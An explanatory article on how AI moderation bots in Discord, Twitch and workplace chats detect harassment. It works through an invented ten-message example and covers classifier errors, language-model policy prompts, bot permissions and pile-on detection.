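# How AI moderators decide when to step into harassment in group chats

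## What an AI moderator in a group chat does

An AI moderator is software that reads a group conversation and can act on what people write. These bots work on Discord, on Twitch and in workplace chat, usually alongside human moderators, the staff or volunteers who enforce a community's rules. Deleting spam is simple, but harassment is harder to handle because the bot has to judge whether people are attacking someone or playing with a friend. It then has to decide whether to stay silent, warn the sender, remove the message, block the sender from the chat or call a human moderator.

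In an invented example, four friends, Kit, Omar, Jess and Nora, share a small Discord server for a racing game. Kit posts a clip of his car going off a cliff (message 1). Omar writes "you absolute idiot" (2), Kit answers with a row of laughing faces (3), and Jess proposes taking away his controller (4). A bot that reacts to rude words could step in at message 2, which would spoil a joke Kit is enjoying.

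Then Kit writes that he has had a bad day and asks them to drop it (5). Omar sends the same three words again (6). A private warning to Omar would first make sense here. Jess calls Kit pathetic (7), and Nora, silent until now, calls him a loser (8). Three people have now turned on Kit within a minute, and the bot could reply in public, take messages down or call in a moderator. Omar adds that the server is nicer on the nights Kit stays away (9), which is probably the cruellest line of the evening, though it contains no rude words. Kit then swears at all three of them (10), so a bot that watches for swearing would punish him even though he is the one being harassed.

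### What counts as harassment

Harassment is hostile conduct aimed at a person by one or more senders. The target, the repetition and the context matter as much as the wording, so harassment is usually harder to judge than a single hateful post. If someone writes that an entire ethnic group should die, a stranger can judge the sentence without knowing who wrote it or who read it.

Twitch's *Community Guidelines* treat hateful conduct differently from unclear cases of harassment. Twitch acts on hateful conduct, meaning abuse based on a characteristic such as race, religion or disability, even when someone other than the target reports it. When possible harassment is unclear in isolation, Twitch may first want a sign from the target that the exchange was not "consensual banter", where possible. A report or a timeout (a temporary block from the channel's chat) counts as a sign. Twitch set out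 this approach in *Introducing Our New Hateful Conduct & Harassment Policy* (2020), with the stated aim of not punishing good-natured or competitive banter that some communities accept.

Under that approach, the turning point in the invented evening is message 5, when Omar's words stopped being welcome. The weakness is that the target has to act, often after the damage is done, and a frightened or embarrassed target may not.

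Twitch warns its users that some people enjoy banter only from someone they already know, and a bot may not be able to tell who knows whom. In Discord's *How do you define troll-y?*, Ben Shanken, a vice president at the company, says many people would misjudge bullying reports from the platform's large public servers if the reports were exam questions. The piece also describes two tests that Discord's policy team settled on: whether the instigator meant harm, and whether the content targets a particular person or group.

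The first test, intent, is hard for a bot to apply because intent does not appear in the text, although Discord lists clues to it, such as earlier incidents. The definition in Discord's *Bullying, Harassment, and Threats Policy Explainer* requires "intentional actions meant to cause distress or intimidate individuals". Twitch, by contrast, told users in 2020 that its staff would look at what people said and did rather than rely solely on perceived intent. Twitch's version is easier for software to apply because a timeout or a request to stop leaves a record.

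Repetition seems simpler to judge, since a bot can count messages. *The View from the Other Side* (2017) is based on interviews with members of Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum tied to the Gamergate controversy. Some said that messages from one account on one network should not count as harassment, because the target can block the account. One compared harassment to stalking, saying that a drunk stranger who knocks on your window once is not a stalker, but that twenty times might be different. Outsiders often accused the forum of harassment, so its members had reason to prefer a narrow definition.

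The same study also describes "dogpiling", which such a definition misses. Many people message one person, and often the senders cannot see that hundreds of others are doing the same. Each message may be fairly mild, nobody has to repeat anything, and perhaps nobody intends the total effect, yet the target feels threatened.

Pile-ons can also start from a sense of justice. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of harassed researchers, draws on Marwick's theory that a prominent account accuses someone of a moral wrong and its network then attacks the accused. People who join in may well believe they are holding a wrongdoer to account. To detect a pile-on, a bot therefore has to track what one person receives over time, and from how many people, rather than only score messages one at a time.

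### Discord servers, Twitch chats and workplace channels

More than 90 million people use Discord each day, according to its *2026 Transparency Report* (2026). They talk in "servers", spaces that users create and divide into channels. A server's owner and moderators handle most problems there, and Discord expects the moderators of public servers to know when to pass a case to its Trust & Safety team. But according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), Discord found that it needed a more hands-on approach and bought Sentropy, a young company that built AI moderation tools.

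A Twitch chat, which runs beside a live video broadcast, is much faster. For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues collected 244.7 million messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks in September 2021, or about 200 a second across the sample. They studied attacks in which crowds of accounts, many automated, flooded a streamer's chat with mostly anti-Black and antisemitic messages. Streamers turned to their own communities for help, and tens of thousands of streamers adopted moderation bots written by volunteers.

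People cannot read messages as fast as Twitch users send them. GameDaily.biz's *Twitch releases transparency report outlining policy enforcement* reports that users sent 57 billion chat messages in 2020. AutoMod, Twitch's built-in filter, and lists of blocked terms removed 160 million of them, more than three times as many as channel moderators removed by hand. Twitch's own reviewers act later still, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report* (2026) gives their median review time for hate speech cases as under an hour. Although that is quick for a company, a live stream may be over by then.

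A workplace channel has less traffic, but each person in it has more at stake. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Its page *Harassment*, which the agency is now revising, describes harassment as unwelcome conduct based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Harassment becomes unlawful when putting up with it is a condition of keeping the job, or when it is "severe or pervasive" enough that a reasonable person would find the workplace hostile. One petty slight does not meet that standard, so a bot in the channel may encounter plenty of nasty but lawful behaviour. The harasser can also be the target's supervisor, and the employer that runs the bot has legal duties.

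| | Discord server | Twitch live chat | Workplace channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to days; people scroll back | Seconds; messages vanish up the screen | Hours; messages stay on record |
| Audience | A few friends, or thousands of strangers | Viewers, with the streamer reacting on camera | Colleagues, often including managers |
| Who holds power | The owner and moderators, with Discord above them | The streamer and channel moderators, with Twitch above them | The employer, and sometimes the harasser |
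| What a sanction costs | A circle of friends, or the whole account | A place in the chat; for a streamer, possibly income | Standing at work, or the job |

How much a sanction restricts a user depends partly on how the platform designs it. Until February 2026, a temporary suspension from Twitch blocked a user from everything, including watching while logged in. *Twitch splits penalties into "streaming" and "chatting" bans* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the company then created separate suspensions for streaming and chatting. Someone who breaks the rules in a chat can now lose the right to chat on other people's channels but still broadcast on their own. More serious violations bring both suspensions.

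### What the bot can do

An intervention is anything the bot does about a message or a person. The bot can instead stay silent, which was the right choice at message 2. A private warning reaches only the sender and does little harm if the bot has misread a joke. A public reply also reaches the target and onlookers, and it can embarrass the sender. Removal takes a message down, though in a fast chat people will already have read it. A suspension shuts the sender out for a fixed time, from 24 hours to 30 days for Twitch accounts, and a ban has no end date. The bot can also escalate the case to a person, who decides what to do, and it can do this alongside any of the other steps.

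Twitch now prompts chatters to reconsider a potentially harmful message before they send it. In a trial programme, it also paired its *Harassment Education Article* with a quiz and shortened the suspensions of suspended users who scored at least 80%.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the bot on Kit's server flags every message that contains an insult or a swear word. It flags messages 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10, but the harassment is in messages 6 to 9.

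| | Harassment | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 messages (6, 7, 8) | 2 messages (2, 10): false positives |
| Not flagged | 1 message (9): false negative | 4 messages (1, 3, 4, 5) |

A false positive is an innocent message that the bot treats as harassment, here Omar's first joke and Kit's outburst. A false negative is harassment that the bot lets pass, here Omar's polite cruelty. Four measures come out of the table:

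- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harassment: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of harassing messages that the bot flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the bot flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.
- The base rate is the share of all messages that are harassment: 4 of 10, or 40%.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because wrongly flagging innocent messages lowers the first and raises the second. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harassment, while the false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that get flagged. The difference matters a lot in real chats, where harassment makes up far less than 40% of messages and even a small false-positive rate can fill the list of flagged messages with innocent ones.

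All four figures also depend on who decided which messages were harassment. Message 8 is one person saying "loser" once. A reader who saw only that message might well call it innocent, which would lower the bot's precision to 40% even though its behavior hadn't changed.

Many systems give each message a score and act only if it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

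### From word lists to written policies

The bot in the illustration uses a keyword list, the oldest kind of automated moderation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, counts keyword blacklists among the tools that companies used for many years before AI moderation spread. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as "fairly recent". In 2020 platforms relied much more heavily on automation, as the pandemic cut the human moderation workforce while social media use soared. A keyword list is cheap to run and works instantly, and anyone can see why it flagged a message, but it always misses message 9.

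The next generation learned from examples. People label thousands of messages as acceptable or not, and a program called a classifier learns the patterns that separate the two. The best known was Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered free. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Perspective scored text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion.

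It scored that text without using any information about the sender, the target or the surrounding conversation. Messages 2 and 6 on Kit's server have the same wording, so they get the same score, and no threshold can flag message 6 without also flagging message 2.

The scores were hard to interpret. They were not calibrated, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of messages with that score were toxic. Jigsaw had normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any ordinary chat. The company also retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers ran a standard set of prompts through a later version and found that the number labelled toxic had dropped by 49%. Even a carefully chosen threshold could therefore flag different messages a year later.

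Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have told users of its Perspective plugin to switch to general language models.

The third generation is a language model that gets the rules in plain writing along with the messages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy. It infers one from labelled examples, so changing a rule means training it again. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which Discord helped test, take a policy and a piece of content, which can be a whole chat, and return a verdict with their reasoning. The owner of Kit's server could write a rule that teasing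 is fine until the target asks for it to stop, and give the model that rule with all ten messages. The model would then at least have the information it needs to tell message 6 from message 2.

An AI moderator may not apply the definitions it is given. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves. They could steer only the systems that took a policy in the prompt, and adding explicit definitions changed how those systems justified their decisions more than it changed the decisions.

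OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computing power. Its solution is to use small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look and run the slower model on that. This can miss harassment in a group chat, because if the fast classifier doesn't flag message 9, the slower model that might have interpreted it correctly never receives it.

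## Setting the rules and the bot's powers

Before a bot starts moderating, someone has to decide which channels it covers, whose messages it skips, which rules it applies and what it may do without a person's approval. On Discord, anyone with permission to manage the server can make these choices, and on Twitch, the streamer and the channel's moderators make them. These choices can matter more than the quality of the model. For example, if the owner of Kit's server exempts Omar because he is an old friend, the bot will miss message 6 however good its model is.

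According to Discord's *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover*, people searching the web have been able to find conversations from discoverable servers more easily since November 16, 2026. Administrators choose which channels appear. An insult in one of those channels can now reach people who never joined the server, so an owner has good reason to have the bot cover those channels first.

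### The built-in filters

Discord's own tool, AutoMod, is mostly a set of word filters. It comes with three ready-made lists, which cover insults and slurs, sexual content, and severe profanity. These lists work only in English, and Discord keeps them secret so that people can't easily dodge them. Owners can exempt words from them and write their own lists of up to 1,000 terms in any language. An asterisk on both sides of a term makes it match inside longer words, so a filter for "cat" would then catch "locate". Two other filters deal with spam. One is a model that Discord trained on messages users had reported, and the other catches messages that mention too many people at once.

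When a filter matches, AutoMod can block the message before anyone sees it, alert moderators in a private channel, or put the sender in a timeout. The sender of a blocked message gets a private note, and the owner can add up to 150 characters of explanation. During a timeout, people can still read the server, but they can't post, react or join a voice call. Owners can use timeouts for their own terms and for mass mentions, but not for the ready-made lists. In its guide to automated moderation, Discord advises owners to block slurs and other extreme language, and to use alerts for anything more subjective.

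Owners can also exempt roles and channels, for example so that moderators can quote a slur while discussing it. AutoMod always exempts administrators and anyone else who can manage the server, which on a small server may include the harasser.

Twitch's AutoMod holds a suspicious message until a moderator approves or denies it. At launch, Twitch (2016) said the sender would see a notice that moderators were going to review the message. Holding messages spares the target from reading abuse that a moderator would have removed too late. The delay also ruins a lot of jokes, since a reply to something on screen makes little sense three minutes later. When no moderator is watching, a held message is effectively deleted.

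Twitch groups what AutoMod looks for under discrimination, sexual content, hostility and profanity. These groups contain eight separate settings, including bullying, misogyny and swearing, each with a level from 0 (off) to 4. A streamer can set them one by one or pick an overall level, but an overall level doesn't set every category to the same number. In Twitch's examples for developers, overall level 2 puts bullying at 1 and swearing at 0, and overall level 3 puts bullying at 2 and swearing at 0. A streamer mainly worried about bullying therefore gets less protection than they might expect from the overall level, and is better off setting that category by hand. Developers can also submit sample messages to see which ones a channel's settings would stop.

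AutoMod can also learn from moderators' decisions. *AutoMod 2.0* (Petrocelli, 2017) described a version in which a moderator's decision to allow a term lasted one hour. Each time AutoMod caught the term again and a moderator allowed it, the permission lasted longer: first a day, then a week, then permanently. If a moderator refused the term before then, the sequence started over. Petrocelli's example was "Carl Sagan", which AutoMod had at first wrongly flagged as a very bad phrase.

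A newer feature, Smart Detection, also learns from what a channel's moderators do. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) described it as a beta and left it out of its audit. In that audit, the rest of AutoMod missed most hateful messages even at its strictest setting.

### Bots that ask a language model

In 2023 Discord tried an "AutoMod AI" that used OpenAI's technology to read a server's posted rules and apply them to messages as they came in (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Independent developers now offer similar bots. Top.gg's *Modcord*, a listing in a directory of Discord bots, describes one that sends a language model batches of recent messages along with the server's rules and each channel's guidelines. Nox's *The AutoMod Intelligence Update* describes a narrower design, in which the AI judges only messages that Discord's word filters have already blocked.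 This design has the same weakness as OpenAI's two-step approach, because message 9 would never reach the AI.

One bot that uses Anthropic's Claude has unusually clear documentation of how a model's answer becomes a punishment. It asks Claude to score each message from 0 to 1 in three categories and to add a short explanation. Its standard settings are these:

| Category | Acts from a score of | Action |
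|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.7 | Flag for moderators |
| Spam | 0.8 | Delete |
| Harassment | 0.7 | Warn the sender |

Suppose message 7, in which Jess calls Kit pathetic, scores 0.75 for toxicity and 0.8 for harassment (invented numbers). Both scores are above the threshold, so the bot takes the more severe of the two actions and warns Jess. It then posts the scores, the explanation and a link to the message in the moderators' channel.

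The owner can replace any of these actions with a timeout, a kick (removal from the server) or a ban, which is risky. An owner who hates slurs and sets toxicity to "ban" has authorised a permanent ban for a single message that a model scored at 0.7. A separate option, on by default, deletes every message that crosses a threshold, even under "flag", the mildest setting. An owner who picks "flag" so that people can decide will find the messages already gone.

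The bot also sends Claude one message at a time, so Claude can't distinguish message 6 from message 2 any better than Perspective could.

### Turning "be respectful" into a rule

A written policy for a model can be very short. Discourse gives an example prompt for sorting newcomers' first posts on OpenAI's developer forum. The prompt lists what makes a post acceptable, such as asking about OpenAI's products, and what makes it bad, such as drifting into an unrelated field. The model must answer only "ok" or "bad".

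Respect is harder to define than topic. Suppose the posted rule on Kit's server is "be respectful". The model has to guess whether calling a friend an idiot breaks it. "No insults" would be clearer, but it would make the same mistakes as a word list. The rule has to cover what happens after someone asks for the teasing to stop, and the bot has to send the model enough of the conversation to include that request. The owner might end up with something like this:

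> Members may tease each other. Flag a message that mocks a member, or tries to make them feel unwelcome, after they have asked for it to stop, even if the wording is polite. Flag a message that joins two or more people already attacking the same member. Do not flag that member for answering back, or anyone for quoting an insult to report it. If you cannot tell who the message is about or whether they mind, answer "unclear". Otherwise answer "flag" or "leave", and quote the earlier message that decided it.

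Examples close to the line help to show what the owner means:

| Leave | Flag |
|---|---|
| "You absolute idiot", under a clip Kit posted for laughs | The same words after Kit has asked them to drop it |
| "Let's race without Kit tonight, he's at work" | "It's nicer here on the nights Kit stays away" |
| "Omar just called me a loser, can a moderator look?" | "Loser", from the third person in a row |

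The message "Fine, I'll stop, but it was a terrible corner" is ambiguous, so the correct label is "unclear". If the prompt allows only "ok" or "bad", the model has to choose one of those instead.

This rule works best when the target speaks up, and Kit could exploit it by asking for peace and then attacking Omar. The owner should also check whether the wording changes the bot's verdicts, since Chance and Chang found that definitions of reclaimed slurs changed models' explanations more than their decisions. The simplest check is to run the prompt on messages that moderators have already handled.

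### What students found when they built such bots

*Building an LLM-Powered Content Moderation Bot in the Classroom* (Grossman, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) examines Discord bots from a 2024 Stanford University course. The 161 students worked in groups of about five. Each group picked one kind of abuse, built a bot to detect it and measured the bot's errors. Every group had one Discord channel that stood in for a platform and another for moderators. The researchers then interviewed 16 students from 12 groups that had used language models.

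Most of those students thought the language models did better than older methods, especially on hard cases. When a model disagreed with a student's label, the student often sided with the model after rechecking. But the students were volunteers judging their own coursework, and the only results the study gives in full are weaker. A group that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find "pig-butchering" scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone for weeks before asking for money, reported 75% accuracy, 90% precision and 58% recall.

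The 90% precision would not hold in a real chat. Together, the three figures imply that about half the test items were scams and that the bot flagged roughly 7% of the innocent ones. If 1% of items were scams, the bot would catch about 6 of the 10 scams in every 1,000 items and wrongly flag about 68 innocent items, so its precision would be around 8%. The researchers note that students often tested on collections with far too much harmful content.

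Small changes to a prompt changed the models' answers, and a prompt that worked with one model could fail with another. Long prompts often caught more of a specific harm but made the models reason worse. Asking a model to work step by step helped many groups. One student concluded that a policy should "either specify everything or nothing", because a model given one example of bullying might enforce the rule only against that example. This is a valid objection to the table of examples above, and another reason to test a prompt with and without examples.

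Several of the errors came from missing context. A bot meant to catch hate speech flagged the compliment "Asian people are the shit". GPT-4o could define a pig-butchering scam accurately but had trouble recognising one, partly because most of the conversation looks like friends chatting. When one group added to its bot's prompt that these scammers appeal to people's kindness, the bot began flagging harmless chats.

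Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the error rates are out of date. But even a better model can't use messages that the bot doesn't send it.

### The work moderators want to keep

In *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), researchers spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. They watched moderators' private discussions and asked them to talk through particular decisions. Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, ran the study with a consultancy and built a product from it, so it had an interest in finding uses for AI. Even so, many of the moderators were wary of AI.

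All 13 communities had times or places where the written rules loosened. A Discord server about UFOs banned personal attacks and spam, but it also had a channel for settling conflicts, where members called each other names for hours. Moderators there still removed racist slurs and bullying. A bot that knew only the posted rules would have flagged much of that channel, so an owner has to write down the rules as moderators enforce them, channel by channel. Moderators may find in the process that they disagree. The researchers saw pairs reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the community.

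The study distinguishes "shielding" (removing harmful content and people) from "shepherding" (coaching members who mean well). On one small Discord server, a moderator handled a fight between two regulars by temporarily muting both and privately messaging each to find out what was wrong. Moderators did not want to automate shepherding, and many found it the most meaningful part of the role. They did ask for help preparing for it, such as summaries of a member's history and explanations of rules that they could edit before sending.

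The moderators mostly wanted to understand messages faster, and weren't asking for automatic removal. In a Reddit community about gender, someone replied to a post about queer experiences with a long story containing the words "I'm a real woman", which could have been pride or a jab at trans women. The moderator looked up the writer's history, found activity in anti-trans communities and removed the comment. A bot that reads only one server could not have found that history. Letting it search members' activity elsewhere would give it considerable power, and the owner should decide openly whether to allow that.

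Emergencies were different for one moderator from an area prone to natural disasters, who said that an "overzealous" bot would be fine during a hurricane, when a blackout could cut off the whole moderation team.

### Assistants without a moderator's mandate

Some group chats contain a general AI assistant that nobody appointed as a moderator. Discord added one, Clyde, in 2023. According to the announcement quoted in TweakTown's *Discord goes all-in on AI, will use OpenAI to upgrade Clyde chatbot*, Clyde would answer questions, recommend playlists and chat with anyone who typed its name. A separate tool, AutoMod AI, was meant to look for broken rules and alert a moderator. Owners could turn Clyde off, according to PC Gamer's *Discord is injecting AI into every server, starting with ChatGPT*.

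The division makes sense, though a product launch is thin evidence for a principle. Members who call an assistant for a playlist haven't agreed to let it police them. It may not know the server's rules, and anyone it rebukes unfairly has no obvious person to appeal to. But it shouldn't ignore a direct request. If Kit typed the assistant's name and asked how to make the others stop, it should tell him how to block them and reach a moderator. Without such a request, it should leave the argument alone. An owner who wants it to do more can give it rules and a channel for alerts, and should tell the members.

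### A starting set of powers

Discord's recent mistaken bans show why a promise of human review is not enough. Its safety system compares images with known harmful material, and staff are supposed to check each match before anyone loses an account. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a bug let bans go ahead without that check, and people lost their accounts over pictures of chessboards and *Minecraft* inventories. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) puts the number of mistaken bans at about 8,200.

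A server owner can prevent this more reliably by withholding Discord's permission to ban people than by trusting the bot's settings, because without that permission the bot can't ban anyone, whatever bugs it has. Limiting the bot's permissions also improves security. Discord warns that ordinary users have sometimes got past a moderation bot's own checks and run its commands, so a harasser could gain any power the bot holds.

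For a server with a few volunteer moderators, a cautious owner could begin here:

| Power | Starting setting |
|---|---|
| Reading | Public text channels, with a notice to members; looser rules for channels meant for arguments |
| Blocking before posting | Mass mentions, and slurs that nobody on the server may use |
| Alerting moderators | Everything the language model flags or finds unclear, with the surrounding messages and any past warnings |
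| Writing to members | The bot drafts, and a moderator edits and sends |
| Timeouts | Five minutes, only during a flood of abuse or when no moderator can get online |
| Kicks and bans | None |

This is somewhat slower, so Kit might read messages 7, 8 and 9 before a moderator arrived. Holding suspect messages for review would be better than alerts on a busy Twitch channel, where a message matters for only a few seconds. But on a Discord server where people know each other, a late response is usually easier to repair than a wrong punishment.

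The plan's bigger weakness is that it depends on people who may have no time. Gilbert (2026), a volunteer moderator of a large history forum on Reddit, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that moderators are overworked and poorly supported. Her own team has banned real people it mistook for bots. A Stanford group working on cyberbullying chose precision over recall to avoid overloading its imagined moderators. If the alerts pile up unread, the owner should first narrow the rule that produces them, because a bot that raises too many false alarms is a poor candidate for more power.

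When the alerts prove reliable, the owner can extend the bot's powers, as Twitch once extended AutoMod's word lists. If moderators keep agreeing with the bot about insults that follow a request to stop, the bot could hide those messages by itself for a day, then for a week. It would lose this power as soon as a moderator reversed one of its decisions. This works only if moderators read each case before they agree, and a tired volunteer with forty alerts may not do so.

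## Telling harassment from banter, argument and self-defence

The better the bot recognises harassment, the more of those forty alerts will deserve a moderator's time, and rude language is a poor guide. For *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020), annotators read the threads around aggressive tweets and said whether they thought each tweet was cyberbullying. A majority said yes for only 10.5% of the tweets. Of the five criteria in the study's title, harmful intent had the strongest link to their answers.

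To gather evidence of intent, a bot can work through five steps:

1. Collect the recent messages.
2. Work out who is addressing whom.
3. Check the history between the two people.
4. Judge what the message does.
5. Output a score with a reason.

### Collecting the recent messages

Suppose Jess tells Omar that he drives like a shopping trolley, Omar replies that she parks like a falling piano, and they carry on like this for twenty messages. Each message would be an insult on its own, but the exchange is banter because the two friends insult each other about equally and neither has asked to stop. The bot has to read enough of the exchange to see this, just as it needs message 5 in Kit's case.

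The right amount of context depends on the chat. Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, gave a language model each message along with the preceding ten seconds of chat. That could be dozens of lines in a busy Twitch channel, but on Kit's server it would often be nothing. A bot on a small server should read a set number of earlier messages instead of a set number of seconds, and it should always include the message that someone is replying to.

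Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *Words Like Knives*, measured how much the surrounding conversation helps models judge a line. They had GPT-4 write conflicts between friends, partners and relatives, then asked people to rate how problematic each line was in 120 of these conversations. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the same lines, first alone and then with the whole conversation. Seeing the conversation raised every model's F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, by 1 to 9 points. The best score was still only 53, although matching people's ratings on a four-point scale is harder than answering yes or no, and newer models may do better.

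More text doesn't always help a model detect hate speech. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, adding previous replies gave a 6-point improvement in identifying whom a hateful comment targeted. In others, generic extra context made little difference or worsened the results.

### Working out who is addressing whom

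Suppose Omar wants to ban heavy cars from the group's racing league. Nora calls it an idiotic rule, Omar says she's talking rubbish, and the exchange gets heated. They are still arguing about a rule. If Nora called Omar an idiot, she would be targeting a person, and the bot would have more reason to check the earlier messages. It can use reply links, tagged names and the order of messages to identify the target, and it should be able to label the target as "an idea" or "unclear".

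Current models mistake the word "you" for a sign of hostility. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language models with crowd workers on comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but cleared the sentence when the researchers changed "you" to "they". All seven models in the study over-flagged comments containing such words. Haiku did so even on Wikipedia talk pages when the researchers asked it specifically about personal attacks.

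Harassers often address their targets as "you", so a bot can't ignore the word, but friends also use it when they joke, argue or offer help.

Replies deeper in a thread contain more "you"s, and Haiku overstated how much toxicity rose with each level of reply. Showing it the parent comment (the one being replied to) increased the overstatement from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. When both comments addressed someone, Haiku wrongly flagged 36% of first-level replies and 50% of those at least five levels down. For people, the parent comment seems to clear up misunderstandings. Raters who could read it called 1.2% of replies toxic, while the original raters, who saw each comment alone, called 7.2% toxic.

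A bot may raise the most false alarms in long back-and-forths between two people, a form that both banter and arguments take. Before relying on a model's alerts, an owner can replace "you" with "they" in a few dozen harmless messages and see whether the verdicts change.

### Checking the history between two people

Shen and colleagues give the example of a mother who tells her daughter to spend more time at home with her. The mother may be grieving or controlling, depending on what has happened between them. When participants read a backstory that made a character look bad, they rated that character's lines as more problematic.

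The models used the backstories less well. Flattering ones didn't significantly help them spot problematic lines. Unflattering ones helped GPT-4o by about 3 points, but Llama's F1 fell from 53 to 37 and Gemini's from 45 to 37. Llama and Gemini both rated the lines of a character with a bad reputation more harshly than people did. A bot that receives a long record of Omar's offences could likewise judge his next harmless joke too harshly.

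Those backstories were character sketches, but a bot could work from plainer facts. It could record that on Tuesday Kit asked Omar to stop, or that a moderator has already warned Omar. Records like these would also show repetition over several days, which a bot would miss if it saw only recent messages.

The drawback is that the moderator has to keep a file on every member. Members say things in a group chat that they wouldn't want stored, and a language model with access to the file may repeat them. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that AI assistants leaked substantially more private information in group conversations than one-to-one tests suggested. Existing defences gave only partial protection and made the assistants less useful. A leak in a group also reaches everyone at once. If the bot told Omar in the group chat that Kit had complained to a moderator, the people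 harassing Kit would find out.

On this evidence, it is hard to justify keeping everyone's full message history, because doing so would certainly reduce privacy and might not improve accuracy. For this step, the bot could probably get most of the information it needs from a short log of requests to stop and moderators' decisions, which it deletes after a month or two. The part of the bot that writes in the channel should not have access to the log.

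### Judging what the message does

Before scoring a message, the bot should decide whether it is a joke, a criticism, an attack, a report or a reply to an attack. If Nora tells the moderators that a stranger sent her the words "crawl back under your rock", her message contains abuse, but she is reporting it. When Kit swears in message 10, he is answering three people who have just mocked him.

An AI moderator also has to distinguish swearing at a person from swearing about a lost race. Fuchs and colleagues compared their model, Phi-4, with three game researchers on 100 Twitch messages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on whether a message was toxic averaged 0.53 between the model and a researcher, and was 0.55 among the researchers. But in 31% of the disagreements about the type of toxicity, the model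 labelled a message "bullying" and a researcher labelled it "profanity". The model labelled 61% of toxic messages across the whole study as mainly bullying, so the true share may be lower.

The three researchers often disagreed with each other, so the similar kappas don't mean that the model was nearly always right. Their disagreement also limits how accurate anyone can show a bot to be.

### Giving a score and a reason

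Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, had GPT-3.5 apply the rules of 95 Reddit communities. For each comment, the model returned a yes or no, the rules broken, a rating from 1 to 5 and an explanation. In the median community, moderators had removed 83% of the comments it flagged (its precision), but it caught only 40% of the comments they had removed (its recall). An earlier version of the same model, with the same prompts, had caught 63%. Moderators had removed half of the test comments, so precision would be lower in an ordinary chat.

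*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the food-delivery company DoorDash uses a language model to rate suspicious messages between customers and couriers. The model gives each message separate scores from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. In a 2026 talk about the system, Pereira, a DoorDash engineer, advised against asking a model for a simple yes or no. With scores, DoorDash can mask a swear word, block an insult and let the target of a threat cancel the order. It can also change a threshold later without rebuilding the system.

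For Kit's server, the bot's output might look like this (the scores are invented):

| | Message 2 | Message 9 | Message 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Kit | Kit | Omar, Jess and Nora |
| Relevant history | Kit posted the clip for laughs | Kit asked them to stop at message 5 | All three have just mocked the sender |
| What it does | Teases a friend | Tells him he is unwelcome | Answers an attack |
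| Harassment score (0 to 5) | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The reason is useful mainly when a moderator can check it. A moderator can easily verify "Kit asked them to stop at message 5", but not "the tone seems hostile". As with Perspective, a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of harassment.

### Pile-ons in which no message breaks a rule

Suppose Nora crashes on the last lap and costs her team a league final. Within ten minutes, fourteen people comment in the group chat. One posts slow applause, another writes "wow", and a third says "and that's why we lost". Each message would score at most 1 out of 5, so a bot that acts only on scores of 3 or more would do nothing, even though Nora received all fourteen messages.

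*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a research survey, reports that researchers mostly treat detecting hate speech, toxic language and offensive language as judging one item at a time. To catch what happened to Nora, the bot needs a second calculation alongside the five steps. For each member, it counts how many different people have sent them something even mildly hostile in the past ten minutes and compares that count with the member's usual number. A count of fourteen would stand out if Nora's is usually one or two.

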